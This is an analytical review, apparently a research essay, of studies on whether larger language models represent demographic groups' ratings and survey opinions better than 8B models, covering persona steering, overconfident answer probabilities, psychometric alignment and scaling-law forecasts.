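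The same mechanism weakens the case that base models adopt personas better. All the personas in the table raised the base models' politeness ratings, and all but one lowered their offensiveness ratings, which had started too high. Agreement improved for every group largely because nearly every persona moved the model towards the average person. Instruction tuning clearly changes how a model responds to a persona, but these results don't show that a base model contains more information about the groups or uses it better.

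The effect of steering can therefore differ between small and large models even if they have the same information about a group. If a 400B model's ratings started closer to people's, the same exaggerated shift that an 8B model makes could bring them closer still. Comparing the shift with the real difference between groups would be more informative, but Occhipinti and colleagues don't report those shifts by model size.

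### Does the harm shrink within a family?

The published figures do not settle how Llama 8B compares with Llama 70B, which is the most important comparison for studies at 8 billion parameters. Occhipinti and colleagues plot each model's average steering effect but give exact values for only a few, and they quantify the loss for Black annotators only as an average over models. They do, however, write that larger models are "not immune".

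The reported values show no sign that the harm shrinks as models get larger. The largest average loss on offensiveness, −0.080, was in the instruction-tuned Ministral 14B, the larger of the two Ministrals. Among base models, the gains were almost the same for Qwen 8B (0.041) and Qwen 14B (0.044). Every instruction-tuned model defaulted towards White annotators on politeness and intimacy, including both Llamas and every size in the other four families. Two base models, Gemma 4B and OLMo 7B, each the smallest in its family, failed both checks on the gaps between groups. This could mean that the default gets stronger with size in base models, but the evidence is weak.

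By contrast, Wang and colleagues tested the same two Llama sizes and found that demographic personas improved the correlation with groups' judgements at both, though by less at 70B. Correlation is much less sensitive than s to whether a model's ratings are too high overall, which may be why the two studies differ. Neither study suggests that the larger Llama makes better use of demographic information.

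Llama 70B is also the only model in Occhipinti and colleagues' study above 32 billion parameters, so they couldn't detect a trend that begins at that size. All three tasks are in English and use public datasets. If a model saw the ratings during training, its match with people would be inflated, perhaps most for larger models, which tend to memorise more.

### Earlier evidence from POPQUORN

Other researchers had already used the POPQUORN ratings to compare models of different sizes, with mixed results. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how far a model's single rating was from a group's average rating. The 2025 version covers nine models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed, and two sizes of Tulu 2, an open instruction-tuned family.

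The first two rows below show how much larger the error is for Black annotators than for White ones when the prompt names no group. The last two show how much the error for Black annotators changes when the prompt asks how "a Black person" would rate the text, so a negative number there is an improvement. All values are in points on the five-point scale.

| | Tulu 7B | Tulu 13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
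|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error, offensiveness | −.068 | +.056 | +.319 | +.222 |
| Extra error, politeness | +.218 | +.238 | +.270 | +.106 |
| Change with persona, offensiveness | −.073 | −.015 | −.177 | +.062 |
| Change with persona, politeness | −.035 | +.014 | +.034 | +.128 |

Sun and colleagues write that the larger Tulu and GPT models were more biased on politeness. This is true for gender, where the larger models leaned further towards women's ratings, but the race gap on politeness was less than half as large in GPT-4 as in GPT-3.5. The race gaps may also be inflated, because Black annotators' averages come from fewer people and vary more from text to text (a standard deviation of 1.27 on offensiveness, against 0.79 for White annotators), so any model's ratings will tend to be further from them.

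In all four comparisons, the larger or newer model did worse with the Black persona than the smaller or older one. The pattern did not hold for the Asian persona, where the larger or newer model did better in three of four. Refusals distort one of the four comparisons for the Black persona. When asked how a Black person would rate the offensive comments, GPT-3.5 gave no valid answer 71.1% of the time, while GPT-4 always answered. GPT-3.5's apparent improvement of 0.177 is therefore based only on the minority of comments it rated.

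*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2024), an earlier and broader study of six instruction-tuned model families on seven datasets, also found that the effects of personas vary with model type, model size and dataset.

### Closed models and a placebo

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on POPQUORN. Without a persona, GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were 0.22 points further from those of Black annotators than from those of White ones, and Claude's were 0.19 points further. For politeness, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.15 respectively. Neither model favoured men or women. Because the researchers compared each model with individual raters, not group averages, the small number of Black raters per text can't have produced these racial gaps.

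Divided by four to match the scale of s, the offensiveness gaps are about 0.05, compared with the average of 0.023 in Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned models. These figures can't be compared precisely, because GPT-4o and Claude wrote out a single label and Schäfer and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other attributes. Still, these results give no evidence that the default towards White annotators was weaker in the leading closed models of 2024 than in open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

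Unlike Occhipinti and colleagues, Schäfer and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the models placebo personas made up of irrelevant details such as height, star sign, house number and favourite colour. These changed the ratings substantially, in some cases by more than the demographic personas did, especially on offensiveness. But no particular star sign or house number had a distinctive effect, while some demographic attributes did. For example, Claude's politeness ratings changed by 0.16 points with a persona aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 with one over 65.

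Giving a large closed model any persona at all can change its ratings about as much as giving it a demographic one, which is close to the pattern in small models. However, Schäfer and colleagues measured only how much the ratings changed, not whether a persona brought them closer to the ratings of the group it named.

### Difficult texts and sensitive raters

A gap between groups can also arise because they rated different texts. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) examined 219,359 ratings from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash without personas. Only the White–Black gap appeared in all five datasets. GPT-4o mini's correlation with White annotators was higher than with Black annotators by 0.05 in one dataset and by 0.25 in two others. Gender gaps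 changed direction between datasets, which helps to explain why earlier studies of single datasets contradicted each other.

Alipour and colleagues then predicted whether a model would give exactly the same label as a particular rater. Gender, race and the dataset explained very little (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall rate of agreement). Adding other factors, including the label itself, raised this to 0.213. Models agreed less with people on difficult texts, meaning those that divided the raters, and more with raters who found texts offensive more readily than others or who agreed with the rest of their group. Some of the increase comes from the label, because models that often answer "offensive" will often agree with people who do the same.

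These factors did not explain the race gap. With all of them included, the odds of a model agreeing with a Black annotator were about 11% lower than with a White one, compared with 7% lower without them. Race therefore has a small effect on whether a model agrees with any one person.

Text difficulty is less of a problem when comparing models of different sizes. Occhipinti and colleagues used the same texts and raters for every model, so a difference between two models can't come from one having received harder texts. Difficulty could still affect how large the gap looks at every size.

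A model that does not match a group's true distribution can still be more useful than a small human sample. Alipour and colleagues found that in three of the five datasets, both models agreed with the consensus better than individual annotators did. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that models can predict a group's average judgement better than its own members can, partly because a model's predictions vary less than one person's ratings do. Their argument concerns averages, though, and does not imply that adding a persona will improve the prediction.

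## Opinions and self-descriptions at 8 and 70 billion parameters

On the rating tasks, larger models matched people better overall, but several studies of opinions, self-descriptions and test answers report the opposite. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared five instruction-tuned models in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. The smallest, OLMo 7B, did best, Llama 70B and Gemma 27B did worst, and Llama 8B and OLMo 32B fell in between.

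The researchers wrote personas for 15 groups, combining five races or ethnicities (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person). They presented each persona in nine ways, combining three framings with three kinds of description. They told the model that it was the person, asked it to think of the person, or gave the persona in an interview for the model to continue. They described the person in ordinary words ("a Hispanic woman"), with labelled categories ("gender 'female'"), or with only a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").

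The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, 100 for each prompt. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, for the eight groups the polls cover.

For the opinion questions, Lutz and colleagues used the model's answer probabilities to calculate the Wasserstein distance between its answer distribution and the group's. A lower distance is better, and random answers score 0.25. For the free text, they counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black women and "heritage" for Asian women. They also measured variety by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between texts for the same group.

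The averages below follow from the paper's regression results and give every group and prompt type equal weight.

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | OLMo 7B | OLMo 32B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words per group, self-descriptions | 8 | 17 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| Variety of self-descriptions | .35 | .26 | .37 | .35 | .32 |
| Opinion distance | .17 | .25 | .13 | .18 | .25 |

The comparison covers five models, but only Llama and OLMo appear in two sizes, so the evidence on size is limited. The larger Llama did worse than the smaller one on all three measures. The larger OLMo did worse on opinions but had about the same number of marked words and only slightly less variety. The 8B Llama is from release 3.1 and the 70B from release 3.3, so changes in Meta's training may also explain part of the gap between them.

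Lutz and colleagues describe Llama 70B and Gemma as worse than random on opinions. The averages in the table are 0.245 and 0.247 before rounding, so it is safer to say the two models did no better than random.

### Finding the majority answer and still scoring badly

Llama 70B was good at identifying the answer that most members of a group chose. But it scored badly because in 88% of cases it put more than 0.999 of its probability on a single option, and real groups almost never agree that closely.

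One Pew question asks how important it is to believe in God in order to be good and moral. In the survey, 54.8% of respondents chose "important" and 45.2% chose "not important". Even without any information about the public, a model that splits its probability evenly between the two answers has a distance of only 0.048 from the public's responses, compared with 0.452 for a model that puts all its probability on the majority answer.

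The same thing happens on any two-option question that isn't very lopsided. If a share p of people chose the more popular answer, a model that puts all its probability on that answer is 1 − p away from them, while an even split is p − ½ away. The first distance is smaller only when p is above ¾. A model that always picks the majority answer therefore does worse than an even split on every question where the majority is below 75%.

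The opinion distance does not show whether Llama 70B's answers reflect the wrong view of a group or exaggerate an accurate one. The model's success with majority answers suggests exaggeration, and Lutz and colleagues interpret it the same way.

Extreme probabilities can also make a model look impossible to steer. The interview format brought Llama 8B closer to people's answers by 0.019 compared with a direct instruction, but it moved Llama 70B by only 0.002, which was not significant. When one option already has more than 0.999 of the probability, a change in the prompt has to be very powerful to have a visible effect. (The study compares personas with each other and not with a prompt that has no persona, so it doesn't measure the steering effect itself.)

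### Would written answers be less extreme?

A model's answer probabilities might not match what it would write. Lutz and colleagues tested this by asking OLMo 7B each question 100 times and counting its written answers. The distance between these counts and the probabilities was only 0.034, so the probabilities were a good guide for that model. But they tested only OLMo 7B, which had the best opinion score, and not Llama 70B, where the doubt matters most.

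Later evidence from a large closed model suggests that written answers would be extreme too. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 Pew questions with five-point scales. They asked each question once for each of 100 personas specifying race, sex, age, education, income and party, then pooled the answers. The total variation distance between the pooled answers and the real poll results was 0.46.

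The personas' answers hardly varied. Jang and colleagues ran 100 persona-question pairs 50 times each, and 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. Using the demographics of people who had actually answered each question didn't reduce the distance (0.48), so the error didn't come from a poor mix of personas. But when they asked GPT-4o once, with no persona, what percentage of the public would choose each option, the distance fell to 0.22.

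If Llama 70B behaves like GPT-4o, its score would still be low when calculated by counting its written answers. Its extreme probabilities would then accurately reflect how it answers, but not what it has learned about the group. A researcher who simulates a survey one respondent at a time would get those extreme answers, while one who only needs an estimate of the group's opinions could ask the model for percentages.

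Part of the rigidity also comes from using the same prompt every time. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, reworded the question and moved the persona to different places in the prompt, which cut the pooled distance from 0.46 to 0.36. On 50 questions, the correlation between the gap separating Democratic and Republican personas and the real gap also rose from 0.57 to 0.68, so varying the prompt did more than add noise.

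### Asking for percentages can reverse the ranking

Meister and colleagues compared the methods across several models, using 100 American opinion questions, 100 questions from international surveys, and new ratings from 346 people of how likely they were to read particular books. Each model expressed a group's opinions by stating a distribution and by writing a sequence of 30 answer letters meant to represent 30 members of the group. For the OpenAI and Llama models, the researchers also read the answer probabilities. The table gives the total variation distance from people's answers. An even spread across the answer options has a distance of 0.363.

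| | Answer probabilities | 30 letters | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .455 | .318 | .291 |
| GPT-4 | .550 | .278 | .229 |
| Claude Haiku | – | .309 | .254 |
| Claude Opus | – | .325 | .226 |
| Llama 3 70B | .495 | .328 | .244 |

Measured by answer probabilities, GPT-4 represents people worse than GPT-3.5 does, and both do worse than an even spread across the answers. But GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5 by the other two methods. Claude Opus does worse than the cheaper Haiku when it writes 30 letters but better when it states percentages. Two studies of the same models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the more capable one represents people better, depending on the method each used.

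OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how large their models are, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size. Meister and colleagues also left out smaller models, which struggled to write the 30-letter sequence, so there is no 8B result to compare with Llama 70B's 0.244. Their figures average results from prompts with only a persona and prompts that also include the group's real answers to five similar questions, so they partly reflect the help those answers gave.

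Meister and colleagues used a simpler experiment to separate the method from the model's knowledge. They told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models gave to "H" and "T" were far from the odds they had been told. The models came much closer when they wrote out a sequence of flips or stated the percentages.

One possible remedy is to raise the temperature, a single setting that makes every distribution more even. At the temperature that best fits the human answers, GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273 and GPT-3.5's from 0.455 to 0.296, which again puts GPT-4 ahead. Llama 70B's distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. This is odd because a high enough temperature should make any distribution even, which would score 0.363. Either the search for the best temperature stopped too soon or some options had a recorded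 probability of zero. The Llama 70B result is therefore weak evidence that its probabilities are worse than the GPT models' in a way that temperature can't correct.

Instruction tuning seems to at least partly cause extreme probabilities, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that this tuning worsened calibration on factual questions in both Llama 8B and Llama 70B. Some later studies, including *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) and a benchmark of 45 models, avoid the problem by using distributions that the models state.

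A model that states accurate distributions for well-known polls, whose results it may have read, won't necessarily be accurate for a population that nobody has surveyed. When Meister and colleagues asked people to guess other groups' answers, the guesses had a distance of 0.250 (lower is better), compared with 0.225 for Llama 70B and 0.204 for GPT-4 on the same questions. People are also known to be bad at guessing what the other political party thinks, so a small lead over them is weak evidence that the models are accurate.

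Asking for a whole distribution doesn't prevent stereotypes either. With a Democratic persona and no example answers, the models gave on average a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a given book, compared with the 12% of Democrats who said so. Adding real answers to similar questions narrowed the gap considerably.

### The free-text result is separate

In Lutz and colleagues' study, the self-descriptions written by Llama 70B contained about twice as many marked words as those by Llama 8B and were less varied. The way of reading answer probabilities can't have made the larger model look worse here, because the researchers analysed the text the models wrote.

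The two results may still share a cause. A model that concentrates its probability on a few next words writes similar texts each time, which lowers variety. It also tends to produce more marked words, because when 100 texts for one group are nearly the same, even a small difference from another group's texts becomes statistically significant. The marked-word count and the variety score are therefore not independent evidence. But anyone who asks Llama 70B for 100 self-descriptions will get repetitive ones, so in this case the concentration is a fault in the output.

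Persona wording matters about as much as model size. Averaged over self-descriptions and bios, explicit descriptions such as "a Hispanic woman" produced about 19 marked words in Llama 70B and 8 in Llama 8B. With surnames instead, the counts fell to about 5 and 2, narrowing the gap between the models from 11 words to 3.

Some of that improvement may come from the models missing the cue. Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes assumed that people with surnames common among Black Americans lived in France, and wrote about, for example, a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris. Such texts avoid stereotypes of Black Americans but don't represent them any better.

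Llama 70B's texts were less varied overall than Llama 8B's, but their variety differed less between genders. Texts for nonbinary personas scored 0.047 lower on variety than texts for men in Llama 8B, and only 0.006 lower in Llama 70B, a difference that was not significant. The same gap fell from 0.036 in OLMo 7B to 0.023 in OLMo 32B. In Llama, the gap closed because the texts for men became much more uniform, so a smaller gap between groups is not enough to show progress.

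Although every prompt was in English, models sometimes answered in another language when the persona was Hispanic, and they rarely did so for anyone else. This is one of the few effects in the study that grew with model size in both the Llama and OLMo families. Compared with White personas, the share of non-English responses for Hispanic personas was about 5 percentage points higher in Llama 8B and 10 in Llama 70B, and about 10 points higher in OLMo 7B and 14 in OLMo 32B. Lutz and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype of Hispanic Americans as permanent foreigners.

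None of the free-text results has a human baseline. Lutz and colleagues assume that the wording of a self-description shouldn't reveal a person's race or gender, and they cite research suggesting that real ones seldom do. That is a reasonable standard for avoiding stereotypes, but it doesn't show how many marked words or how much variety real people's self-descriptions would contain. The result therefore supports the claim that Llama 70B stereotypes more than Llama 8B, but it is weaker evidence that the larger model's self-descriptions are less like those of real people.

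### Earlier models had the opposite problem

Extreme answers are a fairly recent concern. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that older models' answers were too evenly spread. They gave 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters plus GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions ask for facts about respondents, such as their sex, their health insurance, or whether they have given birth in the past year.

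Larger base models spread their probability more evenly across the answers, but most of this apparent effect of size came from a preference for whichever answer was labelled A. That preference was strongest in models of a few billion parameters or fewer. In the paper's example, the question about giving birth, a model puts 82% of its probability on A when A means "yes" and 80% when A means "no". Averaging the two orders gives a nearly even split, whereas most people answer "no".

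When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over answer orders, base models of all sizes spread their answers almost evenly across the options, and the trend with size disappeared. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but in most cases they were no closer to the census. Instruction tuning clearly brought answers closer to the population's only in models above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but it was nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

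A study limited to 7B and 8B models would have missed the benefit of instruction tuning on these questions. Still, all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and few have more than 70 billion parameters.

Lutz and colleagues did not shuffle the answer options, so a preference for certain letters could have affected their opinion distances. This preference probably doesn't explain why the small models did better. It has generally been strongest in small models, and it would have helped them only if the popular answers tended to come first.

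The older study also offers an explanation for some findings on default alignment, which is that hedged answers score well against divided groups. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. In those polls, these groups' answers are the most evenly spread of any income level, ideology or religion. The match may therefore reflect how divided each group is, and doesn't necessarily mean that the training text contains more of that group's opinions.

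Rankings of groups are hard to trust at any model size because they can change with the measure used. In Lutz and colleagues' study, all five models were closest to Black respondents and furthest from White ones by opinion distance. But when the researchers counted how often a model's top answer was also the group's, most models matched Asian respondents and White women most often.

### Simulated students

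Larger models can also do worse when researchers sample written answers rather than measure probabilities. In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. They had models answer as real students, described by attributes such as age, gender and eligibility for free school meals.

The measure comes from item response theory, which school testing uses to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the probability that a student with ability θ gets a question of difficulty b right is

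P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The researchers estimated the difficulty of 50 questions twice, first from real students' answers and then from the answers of students simulated by the model. Psychometric alignment is the correlation between the two sets of estimates. A simulated class can be weaker or stronger than the real one and still score well, as long as the same questions are hard for both.

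The table gives the range over three persona prompts, two of which also included an instruction to reason about what the student could do. The last column compares one sample of real people with others.

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, ages 11–12 | .50 to .58 | .31 to .44 | .93 |
| Spanish vocabulary, app users | .34 to .43 | .19 to .28 | .74 |
| First words, ages 16–30 months | .26 to .40 | .44 to .61 | .97 |

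He-Yueya and colleagues conclude that smaller models tend to match people better. In maths and Spanish, the 8B model matched people better than the 70B model with all three prompts, although the differences in Spanish are small compared with the uncertainty (standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.10). For young children's vocabulary, the 70B model matched people better with every prompt.

The exception may reflect a difference between the tasks. A maths question has a right answer, and a model that has learned to give it must suppress that answer to imitate an 11-year-old. He-Yueya and colleagues suggest that training models to be more capable may make such imitation harder. The vocabulary data record whether a child can say a word, so the task is closer to estimating a fact about a child than to solving a problem as a child would. If this explains the exception, the larger model's disadvantage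 should be smaller on opinion questions, which have no right answer, but the study didn't test them.

### Distinct personas, similar answers

In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, Robbani found an internal representation of group differences that the model hardly used in its answers. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) examined both internal representations and answers in Qwen models with 8 and 72 billion parameters.

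The researchers gave each model personas and asked it the same questions about tastes and attitudes under each one. For each persona, they averaged the model's last-layer activations over its answers to get a single vector, then measured the distances between these vectors. For personas that specified only age and gender, the average distance was 7.8 in the instruction-tuned 8B model and 14.4 in the 72B one. Rewording the personas hardly changed the distances at either size.

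The personas are therefore distinct inside both models, but not necessarily twice as distinct in the larger one, because larger models represent text with longer lists of numbers, which tends to increase distances whatever the content.

Changes within one model are easier to interpret. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues added education, decision-making style and background to the personas, the personas became more alike at both sizes. The average distance between them fell by 54% in the 8B model and 59% in the 72B model. This fits the finding from small models that long personas rarely beat the best short ones, although the distances measure internal activity, not agreement with people.

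The researchers tested the models' answers on pairs of groups that disagree strongly in human data. Across these pairs, they correlated the size of the human disagreement with the size of the difference between the model's answers for the two personas. A correlation near 1 would mean that the model's answers differ most for the groups that disagree most.

| | 8B base | 8B instruction-tuned | 72B base | 72B instruction-tuned |
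|---|---|---|---|---|
| American opinion polls | .30 | .26 | .14 | −.12 |
| Moral dilemmas | .09 | −.07 | −.07 | −.29 |

The highest correlation is 0.30, and the 72B model's correlation is lower than the 8B model's in all four comparisons. On a third task, judging how appealing websites look, a 7B Qwen scored −0.13 and a 72B Qwen scored about zero, so the larger model was slightly better. The larger model failed in every test to separate groups the way people do.

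The low correlations are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose only pairs that disagree strongly, which narrowed the range of human disagreement in the data and so pushed the correlations towards zero. They infer that the model gives every group similar answers, but the correlations could also be low because the model's answers differ widely between groups in ways that don't match the human differences.

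The apparent decline with size is even weaker evidence. The 8B model is a text-only Qwen3 model, while the instruction-tuned 72B model also handles images and comes from a different generation. Either difference could affect how a model answers opinion questions. The paper also reports the same correlation to four decimal places (−0.2646) on the opinion polls for the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 90B Llama, which may be a copying error.

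## Scaling laws for simulating surveys

In several of the comparisons between released models, the larger model also came from a different release, so size was not the only difference. Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own series of models and changing only the scale.

The results of such experiments usually follow a scaling law, in which a model's loss falls steadily as its training compute grows. Loss is a measure of error, so lower is better. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If L is the loss and C the compute, the usual form is

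log L = α + β log C

On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope β, which is negative when more compute reduces the loss. It is also called a power law, because L is proportional to C raised to the power β. With a slope of −0.25, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.25, or about 0.56, so a loss of 1 falls to 0.56, then to 0.32, then to 0.18. The loss keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

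A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters with the same text therefore takes nearly nine times the compute, and so does training an 8B model on nearly nine times as much text.

### A suite of models that differ only in scale

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 base models with the same architecture, 85 on each of three collections of text. They set seven compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. Within each budget, they traded off model size against the amount of training text and found the combination with the lowest loss. The scaling law is the line through these combinations.

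With the text and the architecture fixed, a difference between two budgets can't come from one developer having better data than another.

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested the 85 models (0.2 to 12 billion parameters) trained on filtered English-language web pages. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as family, religion and politics. They defined groups by seven attributes: country or region, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity, and urban or rural residence. They kept only questions that at least 30 members of a group had answered, which left 17 countries and regions, none in Western Europe and only one (Canada) in North America.

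The prompt presents the persona as a partly completed questionnaire. It names the region, gives the person's answers to six questions about themselves, and ends with a survey question, such as how important family is in their life. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer and calculated the KL divergence from the group's real answers.

Divergence fell as compute rose, and the scaling law explained 85% of the variation in loss (r² = 0.85). This is the clearest evidence so far that scale alone improves the overall match on opinion questions. It also suggests that something other than size causes the poor scores of some larger instruction-tuned models.

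Two features of the suite limit what the result shows about 8B models. The line has one point for each budget, so it rests on about seven points, not 85. The suite's models of around 8 billion parameters also had very little training. Its largest budget, 10²⁰ operations, is enough to train an 8B model on about 2 billion tokens. Yi 1.5 34B, one of the released models that Ziems and colleagues tested, was trained on 3.6 trillion. Training an 8B model on that many tokens would take about 1,700 times the suite's largest budget. All the models in the controlled experiment therefore had far less training compute than the 8B models that researchers give personas to.

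### Canada, Pakistan and Myanmar

To study more capable models, Ziems and colleagues used 35 released base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. These models were trained on different text, so compute is a poor measure of their ability. Instead, they combined each model's results on 14 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into one score for general ability. They then checked how well this score predicted the model's divergence from the survey answers in each region.

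General scores predicted how well models simulated Canadians, with an r² of 0.60. The r² was only 0.080 for Myanmar and 0.064 for Pakistan, and with 35 models, values that low are indistinguishable from zero. A researcher simulating Canadians could do reasonably well by picking the model with the best general scores, but those scores would be almost no help in choosing a model for Pakistan.

In Canada, fidelity was most closely related to scores on two common-sense tests, Winograd and HellaSwag, which had correlations with divergence of −0.78 and −0.73. These are negative because lower divergence means higher fidelity. Programming had the weakest relationship, at −0.38. Ziems and colleagues take this to mean that simulating opinions depends more on knowing how people usually think than on formal reasoning.

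A high r² doesn't mean that models represent a country well, though. Across the 17 regions, the lowest divergence that any released model achieved ranged from 0.23 for India to 0.48 for Myanmar. The best model therefore came closest to people in India, even though fidelity was most predictable in Canada.

If people split evenly between two answers, a model that gives one answer a probability of 80% has a divergence of about 0.23, and a model that gives it 89% has a divergence of about 0.48. Both are large errors for anyone who wants to replace a poll.

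The results for Myanmar are hard to reconcile. Among released models, general ability correlated only weakly with a better match, yet in the controlled suite Myanmar's divergence fell steeply with compute, with a close fit (r² = 0.9). One possible reason is that the released models differ in their training text. They include XGLM and BLOOM, two multilingual families that may have learned more about such countries than their general scores suggest, which would weaken the correlation even if scale helps. Another is that the gains slow above the suite's range. The two explanations have opposite implications for a 400B model, and the study doesn't separate them.

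There is also little evidence at the top of the range, because only one of the released models, Llama 2 70B from 2023, has more than 34 billion parameters.

### Groups that are rare in training text

Ziems and colleagues attribute the differences between regions to how much text about each one the models were trained on. They counted the names of ten large cities per country in a random sample of a billion tokens from the suite's training text. They left out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, which is the name of a city in India and another in Pakistan.

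| Country | Mentions of its cities |
|---|---|
| Canada | 27,107 |
| China | 15,235 |
| India | 12,601 |
| Tunisia | 4,215 |
| Libya | 3,862 |
| South Korea | 3,717 |
| Pakistan | 3,627 |
| Myanmar | 761 |

The more often a country's cities appeared, the better general ability predicted fidelity there. The correlation between the r² and the logarithm of the count was 0.7. If the eight countries in the table are the only data points, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.94. Pakistan also fits the explanation badly, since its cities appear almost five times as often as Myanmar's but its r² is slightly lower. The released models learned from different collections of text, where the proportions may differ.

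The explanation is plausible, but this test doesn't measure whether rare groups gain more slowly. It uses r², which shows how tightly the models cluster around a line, rather than the slope, which shows how fast they improve. A flat line tends to have a low r² when there is much noise, but a country could have a steep slope and a low r² if the models vary widely for other reasons. The only regional slope that Ziems and colleagues discuss in detail is Myanmar's, −0.25, and they use it to predict rapid progress.

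Held and colleagues compared slopes directly, though for dialects of English and not for opinions. They measured how well their models predicted written English from different countries, then divided each country's error by the error for American English. The ratio of two power laws is another power law:

error for Nigeria / error for the US = γ × C^Δβ

Here γ reflects the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If Δβ is positive, the gap widens with compute, even though the models get better at both dialects.

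For every tenfold increase in compute, performance on Canadian English improved by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points relative to American English. Singapore's gap hardly changed, while Nigeria fell behind by a further 0.3 to 0.8 points and Sri Lanka by 0.5 to 0.9. On one of the three text collections, a study at the smallest compute budget would have found Nigeria and Singapore within a point of each other, with Singapore slightly further behind the US. At 10²⁰ operations, Nigeria was about 5% behind the US and Singapore about 2%.

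Across ten countries and territories, the slopes correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online when the writing samples were collected. This held for all three text collections, which makes it stronger evidence than the city counts. But the effects are small. At Nigeria's rate, a thousandfold increase in compute would widen the gap by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

Held and colleagues also tested the two components of compute separately. When they increased the number of parameters and kept the amount of training text the same, the gaps between countries shifted much as before. When they trained a small model of 40 million parameters on more text, every country improved at about the same rate, so the gaps stayed the same. The number of parameters therefore seems to change the gaps between groups, while the amount of text does not. Results from 8B models may then be a poor guide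 to those gaps in larger models, even if both were trained on the same amount of text.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to surveys, because a model can get better at predicting Nigerian prose without learning what Nigerians think about religion. Scaling also doesn't always help most with whatever is common in the training text. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the same models were initially much worse at the humanities than at science and mathematics, and most of the gap closed as compute increased.

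### The forecast for Myanmar

Ziems and colleagues predict that scale could bring the divergence close to zero "within a reasonable horizon", even for Myanmar. The best released model has a divergence of 0.48, and the suite's slope is −0.25 per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, reaching zero would take 1.92 tenfold increases, so they estimate that 83 times the compute would be enough.

That calculation subtracts 0.25 from the divergence for every tenfold increase in compute. Under the power law that the paper gives as its general equation, a slope of −0.25 instead means that each tenfold increase multiplies the divergence by 0.56. The two methods soon give clearly different results.

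| Compute, relative to the best released model | Falls by a fixed amount | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10× | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83× | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000× | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| 10,000× | −0.52 | 0.05 |

Under the power law, 83 times the compute leaves a divergence of about 0.16. In the two-answer example, a model with that divergence assigns 76% to one answer when people are evenly split. Reducing the divergence to 0.05 would take 10,000 times the compute.

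The appendix plots the Myanmar law with those of the other regions and describes the improvements as "log-linear". That term can mean either a straight line on two logarithmic scales or a loss that falls linearly with log compute, so it doesn't settle which kind of slope the −0.25 is. If it is a fixed fall per tenfold increase in compute, the sum is at least consistent with the fit. But the line would then go below zero just after 83×, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the real curve would have to bend before that point.

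The starting point is a separate problem, because the slope comes from models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and the 0.48 comes from a released model that probably used far more. Yi 1.5 34B, for example, used about 7 × 10²³, roughly 7,000 times the suite's maximum. If the best model for Myanmar used a similar amount, a power law with a slope of −0.25 would imply a divergence of about 4.4 for the largest models in the suite. But spreading the probability evenly over ten options can never give more than 2.3. So either −0.25 isn't a power-law slope, or the gains had already slowed considerably before reaching the released models.

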